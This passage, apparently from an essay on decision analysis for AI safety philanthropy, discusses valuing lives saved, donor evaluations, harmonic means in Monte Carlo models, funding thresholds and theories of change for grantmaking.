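3. Over ten years, this removes a risk of 1.2 in 100,000 for each of 340 million people, or about 4,100 expected deaths.
4. The cost was at most about $3 billion, so the country paid around $0.75 million per life.

If a life is valued at $750,000, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses, even his published equation gives zero spending at the baseline.

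If deflecting asteroids is cheap, a country can pay little per life saved and still be willing to pay much more, so the comparison doesn't prove that Americans value their lives so little. Chevalier's calculation rules this out by assuming that each further dollar achieves as much as the last, and she notes that diminishing returns would raise the implied value. She also suggests that spending may be low because voters can't easily judge whether a government is spending enough against a very unlikely disaster. She expects this to be even harder with AI, where even the size of the risk is disputed.

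She also doubts that countries would act as Jones's typical American does. A country that pays for safety research protects everyone, so other countries can benefit without paying. If a country restrains its AI companies, poorer countries with more to gain from fast growth may take bigger risks.

Despite these problems, a model like Jones's can easily be worth building. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of moving $310 billion to a use twice as good, that chance would be worth $310,000, probably more than the paper cost to write. Finding an error in the model can be worth as much.

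### A charity evaluator for AI safety

Most donors face smaller decisions, and they might share the cost of a model. In global health, GiveWell does the research once and thousands of people follow its advice. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone did the same for AI safety. He wanted estimates, even rough ones, of how much a $10 million donation would lower the risk of extinction.

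Michael Dickens replied in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that no one could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He still thought rough estimates were underrated and offered to make them on commission.

Claire Zabel objected that each estimate would soon go out of date, and that AI safety probably has far fewer small and medium-sized donors who would respond to one. Both objections bear on the value of information, which depends on how much money an evaluation guides and for how long. Suppose an evaluation costs $500,000 and makes the money it guides 20% more effective. To break even, it has to stay valid for 15 months if it guides $2 million a year, but only about nine days if it guides $100 million a year.

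The biggest funders therefore gain the most from such research, and they can do it privately. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, told the forum that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates as part of a method that differs somewhat from GiveWell's. It looks across technical research, training and policy for the best opportunities for an additional donor. This serves its clients, but outsiders can't check the inputs or reuse the work.

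Austin Chen of Manifund compared AI safety to early-stage venture capital, where investors bet on unproven teams with little data to analyse. He added that few people are good at this sort of analysis, and that publishing criticism of people one knows in such a close-knit field takes a thick skin. In April 2026 he pointed to grantmaking.ai, an initiative looking for people to do such analysis at scale.

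Zabel also listed philosophical questions that complicate comparisons between AI safety and global health, such as how to value future people and how many there might be. Neel Nanda agreed that any estimate that ignored disagreements about these questions was "pretty doomed". He suggested grouping people's views into a few worldviews and estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under each.

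This could work well because a donor wouldn't have to accept anyone else's probabilities. For example, the value of two projects might depend on whether AGI arrives within five years.

| Project | Good done if AGI arrives within five years | Good done if it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

Project A is better for anyone who puts the chance of early AGI above 6/13, or about 46%, and project B is better for everyone else. A donor who puts the chance at 80% and one who puts it at 20% can use the same table and choose different projects. Only donors near 46% would gain much from a better forecast, but they lose little by guessing wrong because the projects are nearly equal for them.

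Nanda's approach still requires someone to estimate the four numbers in the table, which is most of Dickens's difficulty. It would remove one source of dispute, but the effect of a research grant would be no easier to measure.

### When a single number is enough

Monte Carlo simulation adds work, and some modellers think it is usually unnecessary. One forum commenter who had run many simulations has mostly stopped, because a donor who wants to do the most expected good needs only the mean, and ordinary arithmetic is enough to calculate the mean for sums and products of independent inputs.

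Division needs more care, because a modeller who wants the mean benefit per dollar has to divide by the harmonic mean of the cost, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. In the log-normal version of NunoSempere's model, the harmonic means are about 981 people, $99,800 a year and 4.43 years, which multiply to $434 million. Dividing that by the mean risk removed, 51.7 basis points, gives $8.4 million per basis point, the same answer as before, without a simulation. Using ordinary averages for the three cost factors would give about $29 million per basis point.

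A mean is enough for a donor who must choose today among options with independent inputs, but it can't show whether to investigate first. In the example of the safe and the risky project, the means are 10 and 8, and a donor who saw only those would find no reason to investigate. The spread shows that finding out more could be worth up to 6 units per dollar. A modeller also needs the spread to calculate how often one project beats another, or to advise a donor who wants to avoid the worst results.

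### Doing without a full model

Many decisions depend only on whether a project meets a threshold. A funder who will pay up to $100 million per basis point of existential risk removed only needs to know whether a $10 million project removes at least 0.1 basis points, not whether it removes 0.2 or 2. NunoSempere's thresholds for existential-risk projects work the same way.

When nobody can measure an input, working backwards from the decision can also show what value would change the choice. Suppose the student with the career calculator could donate $200,000 a year. With the other stated inputs unchanged, research is the better choice if each doubling of the field cuts AI risk by more than 0.4%. The student couldn't say whether the true figure was 3% or 10%, but may be fairly confident that it is above 0.4%. If so, refining that estimate has almost no value, and the student would do better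 to spend the time estimating the chance of doing harm.

GiveWell's rule of thumb was to fund charities at least ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people. Froolow objected that this rule excludes a charity that is certain to be 9.9 times as cost-effective. Froolow would instead adjust each estimate for its uncertainty.

Another shortcut is to ask only whether to do more or less than now. Jones's model needs a value for every possible level of spending, but a legislator deciding whether to add $1 billion only has to estimate what that billion would do. At $255 billion per basis point of risk, it would need to remove about 0.004 basis points to be worth spending. The legislator can support that increase without any view on whether the country should eventually spend 1% of GDP or 8%.

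This kind of reasoning can indicate whether to do more or less of something, but not how much to do. It can also mislead when work achieves nothing until there is enough of it, as Bates argued about inventing new foods. And "more AI safety" covers projects that might work against each other, such as research that helps companies release models sooner and a campaign to make them wait.

A theory of change avoids numbers altogether. It sets out the steps by which a project is supposed to lead to a good result, so that other people can attack each one. For a new interpretability method, the steps might be:

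1. The method detects deception that existing tests miss.
2. AI companies adopt it.
3. They delay a release when it finds something.
4. The delay doesn't simply let a less careful company go first.

A grantmaker who learns that companies routinely ignore such findings can reject the project at step 3, without estimating its effect on extinction risk. Writing out the steps also reveals possible harms. The career calculator left out questions like step 4, which its critic wanted the student to answer before choosing a job.

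Two projects can both have a plausible theory of change while one is a hundred times as cost-effective as the other. Grantmakers can't see that difference from a list of the steps in each theory unless somebody adds at least rough numbers. *Good Judgment with Numbers* defends GiveWell on similar grounds against a critic who mocked it for hedging its calculations with phrases such as "very rough guess". GiveWell admits that its figures are rough and treats them as one input to its verdicts. A grantmaker can do the same with AI safety projects by writing down the steps, estimating a range for each, and spending further effort only where a different answer would change the funding decision.
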